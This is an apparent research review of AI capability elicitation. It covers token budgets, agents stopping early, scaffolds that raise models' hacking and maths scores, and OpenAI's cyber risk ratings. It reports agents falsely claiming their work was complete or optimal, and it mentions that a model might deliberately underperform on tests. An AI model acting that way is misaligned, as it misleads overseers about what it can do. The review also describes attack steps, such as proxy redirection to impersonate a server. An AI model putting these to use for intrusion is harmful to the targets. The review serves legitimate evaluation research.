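A 100-million-token run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, and testers have to pay for repeated runs to get a reliable success rate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens and introduces software that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the software avoided 57 to 97% of the planned runs.

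### How a token cap shortens the time horizon

AISI also uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate time horizons. Its staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to find the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept this low limit to compare new models with old ones.

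When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The direction of this change is much more certain than the exact figures. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million cap, its latest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, which can keep estimates within bounds when almost every attempt succeeds. The fitting method may also have affected the 2-hour figure, which is surprisingly low given that GPT-5.5 had already solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens.

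A token cap affects the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI compared the human time for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The two were related by a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with an exponent of 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, that is roughly a thousandfold increase, while the fitted exponents imply at most a 60-fold increase, so the guide's figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

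The same relationship explains why a cap can make progress look slower. Suppose every task needs a million tokens per hour of human work, and three models released six months apart can handle tasks of up to 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. With a large budget, a tester would see the horizon quadruple every six months. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the first two results would stay the same, but the third model would run out of tokens on any task longer than 2.5 hours. Its measured horizon would be 2.5 hours instead of 8, and progress would seem to have almost stopped.

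AISI's real data show a milder version of this. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Both are much shorter than AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, which also used the smaller budget. That estimate covered a longer period and came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the budget accounts for only part of the difference.

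A larger token budget does not always change how models compare with each other. AISI matched open-weight models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models of similar hacking ability. It paired GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task.

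## Effort: agents that stop before they have used their budget

A larger token budget helps only if the model uses it. AISI's scaffold prompted the model to try again after every answer, but most scaffolds let the model decide when it has finished, and models often stop early. Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes a task in which agents left much of their budget unused. In follow-up experiments published in June 2026, the company's researchers roughly doubled scores on this task by changing the prompt and passing the work to fresh agents. The weights stayed the same, so the original scores must have reflected how much effort the model put in as well as what it could do.

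### Learning what a hidden judge likes

The agent had to write instructions for poems that a judge would score highly, without seeing the judge's criteria. In most of the experiments, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems, and another copy of Opus 4.6 judged them. Each of the five judges had its own list of stylistic features, inspired by a poet such as Milton, and gave partial credit for each one.

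Suppose the agent first instructs Haiku to write solemnly and asks for 20 poems. Haiku writes them on 20 topics, and the judge scores each one. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget, so the agent has now used 20. If the poems with long sentences scored highest, the agent can ask for long sentences in the next batch and see whether the scores rise. It can continue until the labels run out or submit its final instructions earlier. The researchers then test those instructions on new topics.

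Some judges are harder to please than others, so Fulcrum Research rescales the scores:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{seen}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here S is the judge's average score for poems written with the agent's instructions, S_none is the average without any guidance, and S_seen is the average when the instructions come from a model that can see the criteria. A result of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the criteria. Results above 1 are possible.

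The researchers split performance into efficiency (the gain per label) and propensity (how much of the budget the agent uses). For example, an agent that gains 0.1 per thousand labels and stops after 3,000 reaches 0.3. Another that learns half as fast but continues to 8,000 reaches 0.4 and looks more capable. (Real gains are less steady.) As the researchers raised the budget, agents used more labels but a much smaller share of those available.

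### What raised the scores

One change was a short note in the prompt saying that the task was learnable, that near-perfect instructions existed, and that a score of around 4 was far below the best possible score of about 9. A second note gave general advice, such as testing very different ideas and comparing high-scoring poems with low-scoring ones. With both notes and a budget of 10,000 labels, agents used slightly fewer labels than before but about 1.3 times as many tokens, and their final scores were higher.

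The first note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 labels, a larger effect than on Opus. However, the note also gave the agent information, since an agent stuck at 4 can't normally know whether 4 is the limit, and a user with a real problem often can't tell the agent. So the gain shows that GPT-5.5 could do much better on this task, but not that it had simply been trying too little. A long instruction to try really hard that didn't include such information did not help.

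The researchers also changed the scaffold in four ways, and tested each change together with the two notes:

| Change | How it worked | Result with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | After each submission, a message told the agent to keep improving its work | Agents claimed that nothing was left to improve and stopped using labels |
| Spending rule | The final test opened only after the agent had spent 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all their labels, but with little benefit |
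| Handoff | After each submission, a fresh agent took over, with a summary and all the files | Among the highest scores |
| Compression | Every 40,000 tokens, a summary replaced most of the conversation | Among the highest scores |

The notes and the handoff together roughly doubled scores at every budget.

The first two changes failed in different ways. Under the spending rule, agents used their last labels on very large batches that retested instructions they had already tried. With encouragement, the agent in 13 of 15 runs eventually said it had run out of ideas or found the best solution. It kept replying to the messages but obtained no more scores, and on average these runs had more than half of their labels left. One agent described its instructions as optimal with a score of about 4.1.

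Both successful changes shortened the text that the agent was working from, so a long record of earlier work may make an agent readier to finish. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up tasks too soon as it approached its context limit. Compressing the context alone did not fix this, so Anthropic had to hand the work off to fresh agents. The company cites this workaround as a scaffold built around a weakness that later models may not have.

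Handoffs also raised scores when agents without them had already spent most of the label budget. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the researchers ran five agents in a row, telling each that it had only 200 and moving to the next when those were gone. This relay used about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same number of labels, and its gain per token was about the same. The relay therefore got more out of each label mostly by doing more work. Whether a tester attributes the higher scores to efficiency or to propensity depends on whether they count labels or tokens.

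These results come from one family of artificial tasks, with only a few runs for each judge. The company also has an interest in the outcome. Its founder, who posts on LessWrong as zef, works on agent infrastructure, which is worth more if better scaffolds bring large gains.

### Early stopping on other benchmarks

Agents also commonly stop early on long technical tasks. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs of AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. All seven models used the same scaffold, and each run was scored on its best result by the deadline. The model stopped on its own in 66% of runs, typically after using about a third of the allotted time. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early.

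The table shows five of the seven AutoLab models. Gains are in points per full time budget, counted after the first 5% of the time. The first gain column divides the gain by the time available, and the second divides it by the time the model spent working. Brackets give each model's rank among the seven.

| Model | Runs the model ended itself | Median share of time used | Gain by time available | Gain by time worked |
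|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

The last column favors models that stop early, because the first improvements are usually the easiest. But Gemini and GPT-5.5 also ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same period, from 5% to 20% of the time limit.

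To test whether models stop because they have nothing left to gain, the researchers looked at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Models tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score, and in 87% of the closing messages on AutoLab, the model claimed that the task was complete. About 11% of the stops were probably accidents, for example when the model announced its next step and then ended its turn.

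Zheng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the scaffold had started a fresh run whenever a model quit and kept the best result. Average scores would have risen by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limits. GPT-5.5 would have gained 13.4 points on AutoLab, moving from 9.2 points behind Claude to 3.4 ahead, though a lead of 3.4 is too small to be reliable. These figures come from combining recorded runs, so they don't show what a stopped agent would have done if the scaffold had told it to continue. A restart also gives the model another chance to be lucky, but the models that left the most time unused gained the most, which suggests that the unused time mattered more than luck.

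*PaperBench* (2025), which asks models to replicate published AI research, found a similar reversal a year earlier. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early. The researchers then removed the option to stop and rewrote the prompt to encourage work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. They made both changes at once, so the new prompt may explain Claude's drop.

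Long tasks seem to make early stopping worse. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models business tasks of increasing size, with a larger allowance of tool calls for the larger tasks. In some failed final answers, the model had met less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half of its allowance left. These made up 2.4% of failed final answers on the smallest tasks and 54% on the largest.

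### Is persistence part of the capability?

One reply is that persistence is part of capability. Someone who always abandons a project after a third of the available time cannot deliver it, however talented they are, and a customer who receives unfinished work has little reason to care why. This view is reasonable for predicting what a model will deliver in a product that lets it stop early.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a philosophical account on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They give the example of a person who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries, and who still has this ability when distraction or poor light makes them fail. On this view, a model that quits early may have a capability that it failed to show.

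The account doesn't settle how much help counts as part of trying. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that software that chains model calls in complex ways may amount to a new model. A critic could therefore credit the doubled poetry scores to the relay of agents rather than to Opus 4.6. That seems hard to justify for a simple handoff, which uses the same weights and adds no knowledge of the judge, but the objection gets stronger as scaffolds become more elaborate.

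The better argument for the reply is that some early stopping comes from a lack of skill. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence with tasks made of many fairly easy items, such as finding 50 files of a certain kind. If a model can handle each item, failure to reach the required number should mostly reflect how well it persists. On a set of small data repairs and checks, a scaffold that only stopped the model from finishing early completed no tasks, the same as an ordinary scaffold. One that also tracked which items were done completed 25 to 50%. Making these agents continue was not enough because they were losing track of their progress.

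Early stopping can also hide other difficulties. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act as advocates for patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. Only 3% of those early finishes came before the agent had done any work, and the main obstacle was finding a route to the goal. An agent that stops because it is stuck may gain little from a larger budget or an instruction to continue.

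Persistence is partly a skill, which includes tracking progress, noticing unfinished work and finding something new to try. But a lack of skill alone can't easily explain the AutoLab results, since the same models improved their results in similar runs when they continued. A single score combines skill and the tendency to stop early, so a tester can't tell from it whether a model reached its limit or stopped before then.

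The reply is also awkward for anyone who believes that capabilities are stable. If persistence is part of the capability, then GPT-5.5's capability on AutoLab would rise by 13 points when a scaffold restarted it, so capabilities are not stable across scaffolds. If persistence is a separate propensity, the underlying capability may well be stable, but the benchmark score measures capability and persistence together.

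Zheng and colleagues recommend publishing the share of the budget used, the gain for the time worked, and whether the scaffold lets the model stop. This information would show that GPT-5.5 stopped early on AutoLab, but not why. A model might also deliberately hold back during a test, and its score would then understate what it can do.

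## GPT-5's hacking ability: the release tests and what a security company found

A developer's own release tests can also fail to elicit everything a model can do. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3. Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells an AI agent for finding security flaws, reported that GPT-5 was far better than any model it had used before. The two results are compatible. XBOW's result is limited evidence about the effect of scaffolds, because the company changed the model inside its agent and did not compare GPT-5 with and without the agent.

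### The release tests

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of concern, High and Critical. It rated GPT-5 below High for cybersecurity in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release. The company tested the main reasoning version of GPT-5 and a smaller one, GPT-5 mini.

One test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag tasks, from high-school to professional level. GPT-5 worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported pass@12, a best-of-12 score. GPT-5 did no better than earlier models, and o3 still had the highest score on the professional tasks. OpenAI said these results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise the scores substantially.

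The other test used a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. GPT-5 made 30 attempts at each of five scenarios and solved none of them without hints. These results don't rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (its pass@12), but it would still fail all 30 attempts about one time in five.

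GPT-5 mini did better than the full GPT-5. It solved one scenario twice without hints, and with hints it became the first model to break into a simulated online shop. OpenAI says this is probably because GPT-5's attempts were typically shorter. GPT-5's low score may therefore partly reflect effort, like GPT-5.5's score on AutoLab.

OpenAI also commissioned an outside evaluation from Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Irregular used its own tasks and gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns on each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy tasks, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but unlike OpenAI, it found a clear improvement over o3.

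On one task that o3 had failed, the flag was on a computer that regularly connected to a server through a proxy, a machine that relays traffic. GPT-5 first attacked the computer directly and failed. It then found the proxy settings on an unprotected shared drive, changed them to send the traffic to its own machine, and posed as the server to request the flag. GPT-5 was less reliable than this solution suggests. In its summary of the work, Irregular describes runs in which the model identified the right approach and then didn't pursue it.

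### What XBOW compared

XBOW's agent is an elaborate scaffold in which a coordinator assigns work to agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw. These agents use tools designed for language models, and separate software checks each flaw they report. Before GPT-5, the company's best results came from an "alloy" of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, in which the two models take turns during the same attempt. Ziegler (2025) reports in *Agents Built From Alloys* that the success rate on fixed benchmarks with a limited number of steps rose from 25% to 55% after XBOW adopted this technique.

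The company then replaced the alloy with GPT-5. The table shows the results from de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*:

| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini alloy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on internal benchmarks | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other version's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working attack | 24 | 17 |
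| False alarms for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also ran the agent on the systems of real companies that invite such testing. With GPT-5, the agent hacked nearly twice as many targets in the same time, though that time was short compared with a full security test.

If the 23% and the 70% describe the same set of shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 found about three times as many vulnerabilities in total as the alloy. Chance also lowers both figures, because an agent rerun with the same model will miss some of its earlier findings. Even two equally good models would each miss some of what the other found. But chance alone would lower both figures about equally, so the large difference between them still favors GPT-5.

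The "doubling" in the title is the improvement in XBOW's agent when it got a new model. To show that the agent had doubled GPT-5's ability, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks in an ordinary scaffold. If GPT-5 had scored 40% there, the agent would have roughly doubled that score, but if it had scored 70%, the agent would have added only 9 points.

XBOW's results suggest that the ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-5 did about as well as o3 in OpenAI's harness, but de Moor and Ziegler got poor results with o3 in their agent and much better ones with GPT-5. The scaffold is a plausible reason, since GPT-5.5's large lead over Opus 4.7 on GAIA depended on which scaffold the two models used. But the tasks also differed, and the detailed figures compare GPT-5 with the alloy, not with o3. XBOW also has a commercial interest in people believing that its platform brings out abilities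 that a model doesn't show on its own.

### Independent tests of GPT-5

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) came closest to the missing comparison. It tested GPT-5 in three general coding tools on XBOW's public benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. It compared the results with the published score of MAPTA, a specialised hacking scaffold that also used GPT-5.

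Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, built a specialised scaffold of their own, ARTEMIS. They tested it on the Cybench exercises and on a real university network of about 8,000 machines, where points depended on how serious and how technically difficult each discovered flaw was. All the results in the table are for GPT-5:

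| Test | Simpler scaffolds | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's public benchmark | Codex 67.3%, OpenCode 53.4%, Pi 50.0% | MAPTA 76.9% |
| Cybench | CyAgent 45.9% | ARTEMIS 48.6% |
| University network | Codex 38.6 points, CyAgent 19.4 points | ARTEMIS 53.2 points |

On the two benchmarks, the specialised scaffold beat the best simpler one by 10 points and 3 points, and Lin and colleagues attributed the 3-point gap to chance. MAPTA's lead comes from comparing separate studies with different budgets, and it disappears if Codex is credited with every task it solved in at least one of its two runs (77.9%). The choice between ordinary coding tools mattered more. Codex and Pi differed by 17 points, and Pi stopped earlier on many of the tasks it failed.

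Detailed security instructions did not help either. Dhakal and colleagues added them to Codex's prompt in two ways, and GPT-5's average fell to 59% with one and 62% with the other. So a specialised agent seems unlikely to double GPT-5's score on tasks like these, although XBOW's internal benchmarks may be harder than its public one.

The results from the university network give XBOW's view more support, since GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. But each result comes from one run, and GPT-5 found only 6 valid vulnerabilities in ARTEMIS and 4 each in Codex and CyAgent. ARTEMIS also used the full 10 hours that counted towards the score, whereas Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Much of the gain may therefore have come from working for longer.

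MAPTA found nothing on the network because GPT-5 refused the task in that scaffold, though it did not refuse in ARTEMIS. This propensity to refuse was enough to make MAPTA one of the worst scaffolds here, even though it was one of the best on XBOW's benchmark.

GPT-5 did not outperform older models in all of these tests. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points with a mixture of models that relied mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, far more than it did with GPT-5. XBOW's agent, however, did better with GPT-5 than with the mixture of models it had used before. On Cybench, GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 by 11 points in the simple CyAgent scaffold, so it could outperform an older model without a specialised agent.

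Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in live capture-the-flag contests, where it did better than 90 to 95% of competitors (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). This is good evidence that GPT-5 was a strong hacker, but a ranking against people can't show whether it was a better hacker than o3.

A large enough improvement shows up whichever scaffold testers use. According to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, XBOW later found that GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 only 10%. Dhakal and colleagues, using plain Codex, found that average success rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models that completed AISI's simulated network attack.

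### How the test designs differed

OpenAI's scoring could have hidden a real improvement. Suppose o3 solves a certain task in 20% of attempts and GPT-5 solves it in 50%. If the attempts are independent, pass@12 is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{12} \approx 93\% \quad\text{for o3, and}\quad 1-(1-0.5)^{12} > 99.9\% \quad\text{for GPT-5.}$$

GPT-5 succeeds two and a half times as often, but the reported scores are almost the same. Giving each model only one run would reveal the difference. De Moor and Ziegler say that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently than the alloy. Irregular, which averaged success over attempts, also found GPT-5 did better than o3 on tasks both could solve. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 also solved some of Irregular's tasks that o3 had never solved.

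The tasks also differed. OpenAI's capture-the-flag set includes code-breaking and analyzing compiled programs, while XBOW concentrates on web applications. GPT-5 may have improved more at attacking web applications than at the other tasks.

A limit on steps may also have helped GPT-5 at XBOW. De Moor and Ziegler saw it write long sequences of commands in a single step, with the result of each command determining the next. If the internal benchmarks still had a cap on steps, a model that does more in each step would score higher even if it could find no more than its rivals with unlimited steps.

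Finally, XBOW's agent may correct for GPT-5's habits. GPT-5 made shorter attempts than GPT-5 mini on OpenAI's range and sometimes dropped a good approach in Irregular's tests. XBOW's coordinator examines each target repeatedly and from several angles, which gives the model more chances to return to an approach it dropped. If so, part of what XBOW called hidden hacking power would be skill that GPT-5 already had but often failed to use. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that it was too early to say exactly what had made the difference.

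### Would a better scaffold have changed the risk rating?

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. XBOW's live tests are relevant to the second criterion because the agent found and exploited flaws in real systems by itself.

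Even so, GPT-5 would probably have stayed below High. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, describes flaws in web applications as less important for attackers than flaws in operating systems. The card also gives GPT-5's results on four range scenarios, all of which it failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed those four and two of the four new ones, but OpenAI did not rate it High because it was not consistent enough at exploiting known kinds of web flaw.

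This conclusion depends on how OpenAI treats uncertainty. GPT-5's range failures came from OpenAI's own harness, and a better scaffold might have turned some of them into successes. For biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, as a precaution. It did not take that approach to hacking until February 2026:

| Model | Date | Main hacking tests | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Capture-the-flag tasks, 5 range scenarios | Below High |
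| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Professional capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench (real web flaws), 9 range scenarios | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | The same kinds of test, with 15 range scenarios | Treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Public and private benchmarks, expert-led attacks on well-defended software | Critical |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the outside tester, Irregular, got the lower results. OpenAI let the model work across up to 10 context windows by summarising its progress whenever one filled up. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores as 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for the new model. Irregular did not have time to make full use of the summarising feature, and it found the new model no better than GPT-5. The new model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium tasks and none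 of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and 1. OpenAI's internal safety group recommended continuing to make sure that outside tests bring out enough of a model's capability.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three kinds of test. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacked definitive proof that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

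By then, elicitation had become more thorough. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per task, up from 50 for GPT-5, and told the model to continue if it gave up or asked for hints. The ranking of models still differed between tests. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's range scenarios, compared with 47% for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of attempts using Irregular's harness, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% using Codex.

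OpenAI has relied less on fixed benchmarks for its newest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. So it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes expert-led tests in which the model took control of a computer through a well-defended browser. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and explains the rating by what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

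## Other abilities found after a model's release

GPT-5 did better in XBOW's agent than in OpenAI's tests, but XBOW's results don't show why. A clear case of a missed ability needs a publicly available model, an early score or official assessment of that model, and a later, higher result with a known cause. Many of the best-known surprises lack at least one of these. In some, nobody had published a test of the ability before the surprise. In others, testers had used weak tools or a poor prompt, or had stopped after too few attempts. These failures need different remedies, and some apparent discoveries were caused by faults in the test.

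### Abilities that nobody had tested

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for completing English text, on 18 September 2023. Within days, users found that it could play chess about as well as a skilled human player. Carlini (2023) explains the method in *Playing chess with large language models*. The user gives the model a written record of a game, with a header that names two strong players, and asks it to predict what comes next. If the record ends with White's move "1. e4", the model might continue with "e5" for Black. The user then adds White's next move and asks again.

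*Debunking the Chessboard* estimates the model's strength at about 1750 on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. It also reports that 70 of the model's 439 ordinary games against the chess program Stockfish, or 16%, ended in an illegal move. In 53 of those 70 games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the beginning of it. The model was nearly always playing Black in these games and was usually losing, so this looks more like resigning than attempting a move. In six others, it didn't name the new piece when promoting a pawn, perhaps because the tester allowed only five or six tokens per move.

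The case doesn't pass the full test because this model had no earlier score. The well-known failures at chess came from other models, including the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The game notation alone could not produce the ability, because text-davinci-003, an older text-completion model, made illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games.

Even with a suitable prompt, how well the model played depended on more than the position on the board. Carlini took positions from real games and found very strange but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model did only half as well on chess puzzles when the game record contained the strange moves. It may have lost track of the board, or it may have predicted the weak moves that players of such a strange game would make. The second explanation would make the drop partly a matter of propensity. When White played the Bongcloud, a joke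 opening that brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its king too. Human players often do the same, although it is a very bad move.

Users have found mathematical abilities in a similar way. In April 2026, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training, had obtained a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. The problem was one of hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Price had been trying Erdős problems on the model and did not know this one's history. The proof was badly written, and experts had to work out what it meant, but it used a method nobody had applied to the problem before.

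In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The model had been public for only a few weeks, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

These results also lacked an earlier score on the same problem, and a score on other problems might not have helped much. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, which had refuted a famous conjecture, one attempt at each of 68 difficult conjectures. It solved none, so it would have looked incapable of research mathematics on this test.

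Testing more subjects before release and letting outside specialists try the model would catch some of these abilities. But no list of tests can cover everything that millions of users might try.

### Tests with weak tools or prompts

In late 2024, the blogger Dynomight reported that most language models were terrible at chess, then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without changing the model. The two changes that helped most were giving GPT-4o three examples of game records with valid replies and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own (Willison, 2024). Repeating the moves may have helped it keep track of the board. OpenAI had included games by players rated 1800 or higher in the training data of GPT-4, an earlier model, so GPT-4o may well have learned from similar games.

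The best-documented case concerns software security. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) reported Meta's tests of whether models could find and exploit flaws in programs. A model received the whole source file and had to reply with only an input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, and 0.16 on more complicated memory errors. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were still far from doing well on these tests.

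Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran the tests again with a scaffold called Naptime. The model could now reason in writing, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. They also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, so the effect of the scaffold can be separated from the effect of extra attempts. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores:

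| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Other memory errors | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Other memory errors, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the scaffold. With Meta's prompt, the score reached only 0.20 even with twenty attempts. Every success was partial, which required only an input of about the right length. Project Zero announced an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00, but that compares one attempt in Meta's paper with the best of several in Naptime. With one attempt each, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.71.

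The other memory errors are a more complicated case. Glazunov and Brand compiled these programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes hidden memory errors cause a visible crash. This alone raised the score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32, so the original test had probably missed about half of the model's successes. Naptime then added only 0.04 on a single attempt. With 20 attempts, however, it was far ahead of Meta's prompt, so the model needed both the tools and the chance to try again. (Project Zero gave the earlier score as 0.24, but GPT-4 Turbo's own was 0.16. The higher figure presumably belonged to another model.)

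Better tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose best-of-20 score on buffer overflows was 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the instructions mattered more than the tools. Meta's prompt had left out that the model needed to exploit a flaw, and adding a sentence saying so raised Gemini's Naptime score from 0.26 to 0.72.

Glazunov and Brand thought that models would have to improve substantially before they made a real difference to professional security researchers. Meta had greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's score on the test, but it may still have been right that such models were unlikely to transform real attacks.

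Weak test conditions also hid mathematical ability. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics contests, gave several models the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best one for human marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang then solved five of the six problems with each of these models in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025).

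Their scaffold changed only the model's procedure, without adding a search engine or code. The model drafted a solution, improved it, and reviewed it for errors and gaps. It then corrected the solution and reviewed it again, and the scaffold accepted a proof only if it passed five reviews. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so the later steps gave it room to finish. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, but repetition is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since MathArena's 32 attempts had not been enough.

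The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students provides better evidence, because MathArena did the testing and the contest took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with their scaffold.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., October 2026) describes a simple harness for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The harness shows a model each error as soon as it edits a proof. When an attempt fails, the harness has the model summarise what it has learned and carry on. With this harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89.0% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, in one attempt each. In an earlier study's plain baseline, the same model solved 54.5% of 200 of the problems, even with 32 attempts.

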